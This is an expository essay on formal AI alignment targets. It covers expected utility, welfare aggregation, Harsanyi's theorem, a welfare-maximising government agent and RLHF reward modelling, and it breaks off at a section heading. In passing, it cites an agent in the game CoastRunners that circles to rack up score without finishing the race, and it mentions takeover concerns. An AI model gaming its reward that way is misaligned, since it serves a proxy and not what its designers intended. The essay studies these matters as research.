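# Competing formal targets for AI alignment: welfare maximisation, preference satisfaction and value learning

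## What a formal alignment target is and how to judge one

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human intentions or values. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this concern in 1960, before the problem had that name. He warned that people who pursue their purposes through a machine they cannot effectively interfere with "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really desire (quoted in Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*).

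Engineers and philosophers each have a part in working out what that purpose is. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical question of how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them from the normative question of which values to encode, and argues that the two are related. An alignment target states an answer to the normative question as a formal criterion for what an AI system should bring about, precise enough that engineers can score the system's behaviour against it. Maximising everyone's total welfare is one target and satisfying people's preferences is another, and they can recommend different actions in the same situation.

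### From a slogan to a function

A system that maximises something picks the option with the highest score, so somebody has to specify how options are scored. "Do what is good" and "do what people want" don't rank one action above another. To score options by what people want, somebody must first decide which people count, whether to judge their wants by what they say or what they choose, and what to do when those wants conflict.

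Testing whether a system is aligned requires the function just as much as maximising does. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that if nobody fixes the relevant intention before the system acts, almost any harm can later be called "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system did as it should. If transformers later contributed to severe social harm, judging by consequences alone would mean calling the same system misaligned years afterwards. Negligence law avoids this by judging an act on what people could have known when it happened, and Großmann wants alignment judged the same way.

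Even with a date attached, a claim that a system is "aligned" is incomplete. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, treat alignment as a relation, so any claim about it has to say what is aligned and with what. They find that researchers use the word to mean at least three things: that a system reliably does the tasks its developers intend, that deployed systems do not create or worsen bad social trends, and that very capable future systems do not optimise for undesirable effects in the world. Progress on one can set back another. For example, making a language model less likely to make things up limits the spread of misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about an AI takeover may not welcome without other safeguards.

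A good target would not solve every alignment problem. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes badly specified objectives from gaps in information, which stop people from checking what a system does, and from conflicts among the people it affects. A system with a perfect objective can still fail because nobody can monitor it.

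### Outcomes, policies and utilities

An outcome is a state or course of the world. A policy is a rule that tells the system what to do in each situation. A utility function *u* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better or more preferred ones. Since a policy usually makes several outcomes possible, its score is an average, the expected utility, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

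EU(policy) = the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given the policy) × *u*(*o*)

A policy with a three-quarters chance of an outcome worth 1 and a one-quarter chance of an outcome worth 0 therefore scores 3/4.

The numbers can come from people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or choice-worthy. Suppose a person can compare any two options (completeness), and whenever they rank Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam and Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, they also rank Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam (transitivity). Then, for any finite set of options, some assignment of numbers reproduces the person's ranking. The usual defence of transitivity is that somebody who violates it will pay to trade in a circle and end up with the original option and less money. Completeness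 is harder to defend, because it is not obvious that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty.

Numbers that record only an order are called ordinal, and their averages are meaningless. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. If the 5 is relabelled as 10, the outcomes keep the same order and nobody's preferences have changed, but the second average rises to 5 and the second gamble now ranks higher.

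Choices between lotteries let us put numbers on preferences. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, though. If Amsterdam got 1 and Cardiff got 5, Bangkok would get 4, and each new number would be four times the old one plus one. Both scales represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature. This is what it means to say that utility is fixed only up to scale and zero point.

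John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when such a scale exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a person's preferences over lotteries can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if they meet completeness, transitivity and two further conditions. Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that any part two lotteries share does not affect the choice between them. Many people violate independence in well-known test cases without seeming irrational, so the theorem describes an ideal that people only partly meet.

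It also applies to only one person at a time. A second traveller could have the same numbers as the first but see Cardiff as only the least bad option, while the first would be thrilled to go there. Their choices would not reveal the difference. Adding utilities across people therefore needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's, and that judgement has to be based on something other than their choices.

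With this vocabulary one can write down a definition of alignment. An early formal statement takes a human H, a machine M and a set of options, and counts M as aligned with H if, for every pair of options *x* and *y*,

*x* ≼ᴴ *y* implies *x* ≼ᴹ *y*

where *x* ≼ᴴ *y* means that H considers *y* at least as good as *x*, and ≼ᴹ does the same for M. It looks right, and it has a hole in it: a machine that is indifferent between all options satisfies the condition trivially. A stricter wording repairs this by requiring that whenever H strictly prefers *y*, M does too, which leaves M free to break ties.

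The repaired version still matches only the order of preferences. Suppose M agrees with the first traveller that Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff 1, but puts Bangkok at 1/10. They rank every pair of cities the same way, but when offered either Bangkok or a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, the traveller takes Bangkok and M takes the coin toss. The repaired version also treats H as a single agent with a consistent ranking, which does not describe humanity.

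Some targets concern conduct more than results, and reward may not be able to express them. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward at each step and learns a policy that earns a high expected total. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates what a task is from how to express it as reward. A designer might specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of situations and actions). The paper proves that each form includes tasks that no reward function can capture if the reward depends only on the current step.

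A target can be clear and still not fit the format that a training method expects. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and its designer accepts only left at both or right at both. If both policies earn the highest possible total reward, then left and right are each optimal at each junction, so going left and then right must also be optimal, even though the designer rejects it.

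### Welfare, preferences and values

The definition of a utility function doesn't settle which outcomes should get high numbers. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families.

Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection to it is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person a lifetime of pleasant illusions but which many people would refuse to enter. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. They have to explain why an addict who satisfies a recurring craving every morning does not seem better off for it. Objective list theories name things that are good for people, such as knowledge or friendship. Some of these may be good even for people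 who neither want nor enjoy them, which critics consider elitist.

Economists leaned towards desire rather than pleasure because choices can be observed, whereas pleasure is hard to measure and especially hard to compare between people. This practical advantage doesn't show that getting what one prefers is the same as faring well.

A person's values are what they hold to be worth caring about, including the reasons behind their preferences. A smoker may prefer a cigarette now, be better off without it, and care about a forest they will never visit. An assistant with a little money to spend on the smoker's behalf would spend it differently depending on whether it aimed to serve their preferences, their welfare or their values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that alignment research rarely addresses the difference between values and preferences explicitly, and *Toward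 a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that work on value alignment seldom tries to define values.

### Six things an AI could align with

Gabriel sets out six candidates, and the trouble with each one motivates the next.

An AI could follow instructions, but these misfire when taken literally, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent that learned to maximise its score circled endlessly, scoring well without finishing the race. An AI could instead follow expressed intentions, meaning what the user has in mind. This requires a good grasp of language and culture, and even a perfect understanding of an intention is little help if the intention is misinformed or cruel.

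An AI system can learn revealed preferences, those shown by a person's behaviour, from existing data and act on them without waiting for orders. But many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so inferring preferences from behaviour requires contested assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour also provides little evidence about what people prefer in rare situations such as emergencies. Gabriel's deeper objection is that these preferences may not be a good basis for an AI's actions. People want things that harm them, and some want to harm or control others. People who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen.

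Informed preferences are what the person would want if rational and well informed. Using them removes mistakes of fact and reasoning, but somebody has to design the filter between the data and the target. Informed preferences can still be malicious, because on David Hume's view full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal.

An AI that served people's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, would not help them harm themselves. Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about the core of well-being (health, shelter, education, relationships) than about what it is rational to want. But it can be in a person's interest to do wrong, for example by stealing, and in a society's interest to scapegoat an innocent person to prevent violence.

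The last candidate is values, where the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel favours this candidate because moral principles can combine a user's direction with limits on harm to others, and can cover justice, animals and people not yet born. It is also the vaguest candidate, because it doesn't specify which values to use or who chooses them. Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that a later version of the idea replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

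### Ambiguity, measurability and robustness

Some of Gabriel's objections concern what a target means, others concern whether anyone could find out what it recommends, and others concern what happens when a machine implements it slightly wrong.

Ambiguity is the number of choices that a definition leaves open. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a procedure from social science that exposes these choices. To measure how much a language model demeans social groups, researchers first choose the groups and define "demeaning" explicitly, then choose observable signs, such as comparing a group to an animal, and only then recruit people to count the signs. This lets researchers debate the definition separately from the counting.

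*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on findings that, when annotators judge which AI response is better, the stated principles conflict or do not settle the choice in a substantial portion of cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls the room this leaves to annotators "alignment discretion" and proposes ways to measure it.

Measurability concerns what data would settle the open choices. One traveller's choices among a few well-chosen lotteries are enough to place Bangkok on that traveller's scale, but no amount of such data can show whether Cardiff means more to that traveller than to another. Some open choices cannot be settled by any data because, as Gabriel argues, facts about what people do or believe cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do.

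Robustness concerns the true loss from maximising a slightly wrong version of the target, known as a proxy. If *U* is the true target, the loss is

*U*(the best outcome by *U*) − *U*(the outcome the proxy ranks highest)

The unit of *U* is arbitrary, so the raw figure means little. Dividing it by the difference in *U* between the best and worst available outcomes gives a share between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the scale. The maximiser picks whichever outcome the proxy ranks highest, so one overrated outcome can determine the choice even if the proxy is right about a thousand others.

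A target can pass one test and fail another. The number of clicks on a website is unambiguous and easy to measure, but maximising it may be a poor substitute for maximising the welfare of the people clicking.

### Three people and three options

Gabriel and Ghazavi note that most technical discussion of alignment is about one person and one agent. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Procaccia (2026) describe alignment as a problem of social choice once an AI system's decisions affect several people, meaning that somebody has to decide how to reconcile what those people want. For example, an AI must choose option A, B or C for Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the choice determines how well each of their lives goes.

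| Option | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Cleo's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 3 |

In the table, higher numbers mean greater welfare, and a 5 for Ana is the same level of welfare as a 5 for Cleo. This comparison between people is an assumption, because it can't be derived from their preferences alone. Even under this assumption, alignment targets differ on which option the AI should choose.

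## Maximising expected social welfare

The most direct way to make people's welfare an alignment target is to score how well everyone's life goes and have a machine maximise the score. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) formalises this idea. It proposes that an autonomous agent is aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximise expected future discounted social welfare.

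Berdoz and Wattenhofer are thinking about government. A parliament that sets tax rates and public spending can't absorb all the economic data, let alone the pleas of millions of people, and an AI system might do better. But voters have as much reason to distrust a machine with hidden motives and no track record as they would a politician like that. Most alignment tests judge a system after it has acted, so it passes until somebody catches it misbehaving. When a single bad decision could outweigh all the good ones, Berdoz and Wattenhofer want a clear objective and a guarantee of alignment before the system acts.

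### One score from many lives

The definition starts with a utility function for each member of society, covering every state that society could be in. Utilities lie between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, so nobody can be infinitely satisfied or dissatisfied. A social welfare function then turns everyone's numbers into one score. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a family of these functions called power means. For *n* people and a parameter *q*, the score is

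W = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + uₙ^q) / n)^(1/q)

The formula raises each person's utility to the power *q*, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/*q*. With *q* = 1, the score is the ordinary average, which ranks options as the sum does if the population stays the same. As *q* approaches 0, the score approaches the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of everyone's utilities), also known as Nash social welfare. As *q* falls towards minus infinity, low utilities have more influence, and the score approaches the utility of the worst-off person. As *q* rises towards plus infinity, it approaches the utility of the best-off person.

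These rules disagree about Ana, Ben and Cleo:

| Option | Sum | Product | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (6, 6, 1) | 13 | 36 | 1 |
| B (5, 5, 5) | 15 | 125 | 5 |
| C (9, 4, 3) | 16 | 108 | 3 |

C ranks highest under the sum, while B ranks highest under the product and the worst-off rule. Between the geometric mean and the average, the top choice changes from B to C at about *q* = 0.44. A machine built with *q* = 0.4 would therefore choose B and one built with *q* = 0.5 would choose C, though both meet the definition of alignment.

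### Adding time and chance

Policies have effects that last for years and that nobody can predict exactly. To score them, Berdoz and Wattenhofer put the welfare function inside a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The model lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the action. Usually a designer also supplies a reward for each step. In a *social* Markov decision process, the reward is the expected social welfare of the state that comes next. A policy's score is then the expected value of

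W₁ + γW₂ + γ²W₃ + …

where W₁ is social welfare after the first action, W₂ is social welfare after the second, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.95, a society that stayed perfect forever would score 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

The score has the same form as the value function in reinforcement learning, so existing results about planning carry over. The discount factor γ is another open choice. Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify discounting by saying that people prefer immediate rewards. If each step lasts a year, a γ of 0.95 means that welfare fifty years later counts about 8% as much.

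### Probably approximately aligned policies

No machine can compute this score exactly, because nobody knows the true probabilities or everyone's utilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore aim for a policy that is *probably approximately aligned*, meaning that, from any starting state, its score is within a tolerance ε of the best achievable score with probability at least 1 − δ.

Their policy relies on a world model, which estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and on assessors, a random sample of society who report their utilities for the states that the model predicts. The planner simulates many possible futures, averages the assessors' ratings and takes the action with the highest estimated score. For any finite *q* and any tolerances, the existence theorem guarantees a computable policy that is probably approximately aligned, provided that in every state and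 for every action

KL divergence (truth from model) < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8 × (U_max − U_min)²)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For each possible next state, it uses the natural logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability, and it averages these logarithms, weighting each by the true probability. It is measured in nats and is zero only when the model is exactly right.

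Suppose the welfare function is the average, utilities run from 0 to 1, γ is 0.95 and ε is 1, which is 5% of the range of 20. The limit is then 0.05⁶/8, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹ nats. If an event's true probability is 50%, the model may put it at 50.003% but not at 50.004%. Someone trying to distinguish the true probabilities from those of a model at this limit would need, on average, about 500 million independent observations to gather one nat of evidence, which amounts to odds of less than three to one. The limit applies to every state and action, including policies that no society has tried.

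The limit is so strict because errors compound. If the model is off by *d* nats, its estimate of the expected value of a quantity can be off by as much as √(2*d*) times that quantity's range. Here the quantity is all future welfare, whose range is 1/(1 − γ) times the range for a single step. The planner repeats the error at each step it looks ahead, which adds a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), and then acts on its estimates at each real step, which adds a third. The possible loss therefore grows with √*d*/(1 − γ)³, and solving for *d* gives the sixth power in the theorem. Giving more weight to future welfare lowers the limit further, to about 3 × 10⁻¹² nats when γ is 0.99 and the tolerance is still 5% of the range.

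The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a cruder model might still yield a good policy, but without the guarantee. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions, because the policies would maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

### How many people to ask

The planner also needs to know how people would rate the states it predicts. It can estimate the average rating from a random sample, because leaving out any one person barely changes the average. About 740 assessors are enough to estimate the average utility of one state to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whether the society has a million members or a billion.

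The worst-off rule depends on a single person's answer. If one person in a million is worse off than everyone else, a random sample of 740 will miss that person 99.9% of the time, and the people in the sample may all be doing fine. The chance of finding the worst-off person is proportional to the share of society sampled, so a reliable estimate requires asking almost everyone. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore leave the worst-off rule out of their theorem. The product falls in between. Its estimate gets less reliable as the lowest possible utility gets closer to zero, since one very low utility can make the whole product much smaller.

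Even for the average, a guarantee about a long plan takes much more than one good estimate. With the same numbers as before, only two actions to choose from and a perfect world model, the theorem's formulas require more than 30 billion simulated states per estimate and, in a society of eight billion, more than seven billion assessors. These are worst-case bounds, and a real planner might need far less, but they make the theorem impractical for certifying a government at this tolerance.

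### Settling for safety

Berdoz and Wattenhofer also define a weaker goal than maximising welfare. They call a policy *safe* if, with high probability, each action it takes leaves some later policy able to achieve at least a chosen level of expected welfare, ω. A safe policy must therefore avoid actions that make people happy now but prevent any later policy from reaching ω.

A filter can make any existing policy safe, including one built on a language model. It estimates the long-run score of each action and blocks any action that doesn't clear a threshold based on ω, plus a margin for error. If no action clears the threshold, the system stops acting.

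The margin grows with the error in the world model. Suppose ω is 10, half of the maximum, with the same utilities and discount factor. No action can then pass once the error exceeds about 3 × 10⁻⁴ nats, even if every citizen serves as an assessor and simulation is unlimited. This limit is about 140,000 times looser than the one for near-optimal policies. A model that gave a 50% event a probability of 51% would meet it, but one that gave 52% would not. Close to the limit, an action passes only if its predicted future is almost perfect. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a poor model yields a "safe" policy that never acts.

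They concede several other limits. Nobody can measure the world model's error exactly without knowing the true probabilities, so users would have to rely on a cautious estimate. Assessors have to evaluate entire states of society, which no real citizen can observe. The proofs also assume that preferences never change, and they say it is unclear how to model preferences that do. Finally, they treat what people's utility numbers mean, and whether one person's numbers are comparable with another's, as a philosophical matter outside their paper, although the choice of welfare function depends on it.

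### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for using a sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published his aggregation theorem in 1955. It has three premises, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states in terms of what is better or worse for people:

1. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for society, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
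2. So does the ranking of lotteries from better to worse for each individual.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall. This premise is called strong ex ante Pareto, because it judges lotteries before anyone knows the outcome.

These assumptions imply that the overall ranking orders options by a weighted sum of individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities (the numbers derived from their rankings of lotteries), with a positive weight for every person.

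By the third premise, the overall score can depend only on each person's expected utility. In a coin toss between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes. Because society also follows expected utility theory, the toss's overall score must be halfway between the two outcomes' scores. A function that turns halfway points into halfway points in every such case must be a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, so the overall score must have this form.

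Every other rule must therefore violate at least one of the premises. Suppose a coin toss will give Ana a welfare of 9 and Ben 1, or the reverse, while a sure option gives each of them 4. If these numbers are also their utilities for lotteries, Ana and Ben each expect 5 from the toss and prefer it. An agent that maximises the expected welfare of the worst-off person scores the toss at 1 and the sure option at 4, so it overrides their unanimous preference. The product rule does the same. Under Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition, the agent that maximises the expected welfare of the worst-off person still counts as aligned if *q* is set to match its rule.

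Defenders of equality can answer that the third premise is wrong. Suppose that in another toss, Ana and Ben both get 9 on heads and both get 1 on tails. Each faces the same odds as in the first toss, so the premise makes the two tosses equally good. But the first toss is certain to leave one of them far worse off than the other, which, as Greaves points out, gives anyone who values equality for its own sake a reason to reject the premise.

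The economist Peter Diamond criticised the first premise in 1967. If a single dose of medicine would do equal good whether Ana or Ben got it, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for the dose is exactly as good as giving it to Ana. Yet the toss seems fairer because it gives Ben a chance.

The theorem's conclusion still holds approximately when the Pareto premise is slightly violated. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if a group's utility function violates the Pareto conditions by no more than some fixed amount, it differs from a weighted sum of individual utilities by at most half that amount.

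### Does the sum add up welfare?

Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that nothing in the theorem connects the two. Both scales rank outcomes the same way for a given person, but the gaps between outcomes may differ from one scale to the other.

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are all cautious about risk, and the utility each uses for lotteries is the logarithm of their welfare. Adding logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying the original numbers, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights is highest for B. A utilitarian who adds up their welfare picks C instead.

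Harsanyi replied that if we use these utilities to choose policies, refusing to call them welfare is just a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but that there were principled reasons for missing it. Before decision theory, people could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but the meaning of words like "well-being" did not determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Choices between lotteries provide a way to determine this. On this view, the dispute is about how to use a word, and Harsanyi did not confuse utility with some other quantity that was already precise.

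That may show that Harsanyi made no mistake, but an engineer still has to decide whether to build the machine that picks B or the one that picks C. If the meaning of "welfare" doesn't determine the scale, somebody has to choose one.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to connect Harsanyi's theorem to welfare with a proof. They start with a utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare, and assume this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. The utilitarian's ranking can then be written both as a sum of welfare and as a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If people's welfare can vary independently enough, the two forms match only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare. It follows that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions, utilitarian or not,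 must maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

The argument depends on the assumption about lotteries. If people's attitudes to risk track the logarithm of their welfare, no such extension exists, and the old-fashioned utilitarian has to give up either expected utility theory or the Pareto premise. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi could not consistently reject the assumption and that they know of no other utilitarian who would. They accept that someone might reject it because the premises are unattractive, but that is a different objection from Sen's.

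*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) also finds that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. It proves that, in a setting where Harsanyi's theorem holds alongside a similar theorem for a kind of utility that doesn't come from lotteries, the two kinds of utility coincide, and it traces this result to that axiom. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that a defence of Harsanyi by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had both ignored, but argues that the defence falls short on normative grounds.

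### What can be compared between people

Even if von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the right measure of each person's welfare, we still need to know how much weight to give each person. Harsanyi's theorem does not identify these weights, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that a later version of the theorem could not guarantee everyone an equal weight unless the size of the utility numbers was meaningful.

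In the three-person example, changing the weights can make any of the three options come out highest. If Ben's numbers are multiplied by 2.5, the totals for A, B and C are 22, 22.5 and 22, so B has the highest total. If they are multiplied by 4, the totals are 31, 30 and 28, so A does. C has the highest total for multipliers below 2, B for multipliers between 2 and 3, and A for multipliers above 3. Ben's ranking of the options and his choices between lotteries are the same whatever the multiplier, so they cannot be used to determine which multiplier is right.

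The multiplier is also ambiguous, because the numbers alone don't determine whether it is a mere change of units or means that Ben really has four times as much at stake. The philosopher Jacob Nebel's framework replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they are supposed to represent, so that no one can mistake a real change in someone's life for a change of units.

Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats principles for judging social welfare as constraints on information, because each one excludes some kinds of fact from the judgment. For instance, if the unit used to measure Ben's welfare has no meaning relative to Ana's, multiplying Ben's numbers by 4 changes nothing real, so an acceptable rule must still rank the options the same way. The ordinary sum doesn't meet this requirement, because the multiplication can change which option has the highest total.

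The amount of information needed depends on the rule. Berdoz and Wattenhofer summarise the options for rules that meet four conditions: they work for any set of utilities, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of alternatives without regard to the others, and treat everyone alike.

| What is comparable between people | Power means that remain available |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Levels ("Ana is better off than Ben") | Worst-off or best-off person |
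| Gains and losses ("Ana gains more than Ben loses") | Sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | Sum, worst-off or best-off person |
| All of these, plus ratios ("Ana is twice as well off as Ben") | All, including the product |

The first row is a form of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that the theorem holds even if we can measure the sizes of each person's own gains. Comparing Ben's gain from B to A with his gain from C to B involves three options, and the third condition doesn't allow C to affect the ranking of A and B.

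We can check the other rows against the table of Ana, Ben and Cleo. Adding 5 to all of Cleo's numbers doesn't change anyone's gains or losses, and the sum is still highest under C. But the worst-off rule switches from B to A, because Cleo is no longer the worst-off person under A. That rule therefore makes sense only if levels are comparable. Replacing every number with its logarithm preserves all comparisons of levels, but the sum is then highest under B instead of C, so the sum requires comparable gains and losses. The product depends on where zero is. If everyone's numbers go up by 10, all levels and differences compare as before, but C's product (3,458) is now higher than B's (3,375).

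One response to the problem is relative utilitarianism, which gives everyone the same range by setting each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1 before adding. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, B and C then tie at 1.5, and A gets 1.25. But an option that nobody is going to choose can affect the outcome. If A is no longer available, the ranges have to be recalculated, and B beats C by 2 to 1. Equalising the ranges also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is itself an interpersonal comparison and often a false one.

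Roberts shows that even full comparability of levels and differences rules out some reasonable attitudes to inequality. Suppose we judge that, for two people, welfare levels of 10 and 10 are exactly as good as 8 and 14. Halving or doubling the distances from 10 doesn't change any comparison of levels or differences, so we must also judge 9 and 12, and 6 and 18, to be exactly as good as 10 and 10. To hold that inequality starts to matter more once it becomes extreme, we would need a richer scale, on which the absolute numbers have meaning.

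Roberts suggests that richer comparisons of welfare between people might be meaningful but unavailable, in which case it may be possible to estimate them. Surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 produce suitable numbers only if a 7 means the same thing for everyone who gives it.

Whatever the scale, all of these rules are welfarist, meaning that they rank outcomes only by people's welfare. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) defend this by arguing that a change that makes nobody better off is an empty gesture and may do harm. On their view, liberty and autonomy are valuable because they contribute to well-being. A machine that follows such a rule ranks two outcomes with identical welfare levels equally, even if it reached one of them by breaking a promise.

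### Whose welfare?

Defining a welfare function also requires deciding whose welfare counts. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system *directly* aligned if it pursues its operator's goals and *socially* aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. The two kinds of alignment differ when a system has externalities, which are effects on other people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

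One of their examples is a developer who trains a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and then discovers that it increases political polarisation. If the developer is dismayed, the system has failed at direct alignment, because its goal was too narrow. If the developer doesn't care and changes nothing, the same system, with the same effects, is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

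In the three-person example, direct alignment gives the decision to whoever operates the machine. Ana's machine would choose C, Ben's would choose A and Cleo's would choose B.

Korinek and Balwit use social welfare functions, both the sum and the worst-off rule, to describe an ideal form of social alignment. They don't expect anyone to reach that ideal, since societies rarely have a complete ranking of their options. In practice, they ask only that a system respect the rankings on which people broadly agree. This avoids imposing one contested formula on everyone, but it can leave a system with very little guidance. There is no pair of options that Ana, Ben and Cleo all rank the same way, so a standard of unanimity would allow the system to choose any option.

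Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less. They distinguish alignment with a group, such as a company or a city, from alignment with a country and with the world. A company's AI system might serve its workers and shareholders well while taking business from a competitor. The system counts as aligned within the company, and it can also count as aligned at the national level if the country accepts fair competition. An AI system that gives one country a military advantage may look aligned in that country but dangerous everywhere else.

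Leaving someone out can change the choice even if the formula and everyone else's numbers stay the same. The worst-off rule switches from B to A without Cleo, and the sum switches from C to B without Ana. Blackorby and Bossert restrict their discussion to humans but note that animals also have experiences and that social evaluation could take their interests into account. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume in their proofs that the society's membership never changes. An agent that sets taxes or builds power stations will affect people who have not been born yet, and the definition of alignment does not specify whether they belong to the society whose welfare the agent should maximise.

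## Satisfying preferences pooled from many people's comparisons

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner requires people to put numbers on entire states of society. Asking someone which of two things they prefer is much easier, and developers of language models often rely on such comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers pool everyone's choices, fit one scoring function to them, and train the model to produce high-scoring responses. This procedure ranks outcomes without anyone having to write down a social welfare function, and we can work out which ranking it produces.

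### One scoring function for everyone

The scoring function, called a reward model, gives each response *x* a number r(x). To fit it, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone chooses *x* over *y* depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(*x* over *y*) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic curve. An option has a 50% chance of being chosen if the two scores are equal, 73% if its score is higher by 1, and 98% if its score is higher by 4. The developers look for the scores that make the collected choices most probable by maximising the sum of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

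Training then looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward among those that stay close to a reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the model as it was before this training:

maximise the expected value of r(x) under π, subject to KL(π from π_ref) ≤ τ

The KL divergence, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer use to measure errors in a world model, has a limit of τ. Without this limit, training could push the model towards strange responses that the reward model overrates. Developers usually subtract a penalty of λ times the divergence instead of setting a hard limit, but the two versions yield the same policies. With the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(x) × e^(r(x)/λ).

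Pooling comparisons into one set of scores makes sense if all annotators share the same preferences and their answers differ only by chance. If their preferences differ, the scores may not match anyone's. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe RLHF as building a utility function for a "mythical" user, and ask whether a model that serves this user also serves real users well on average.

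### Pooling as voting

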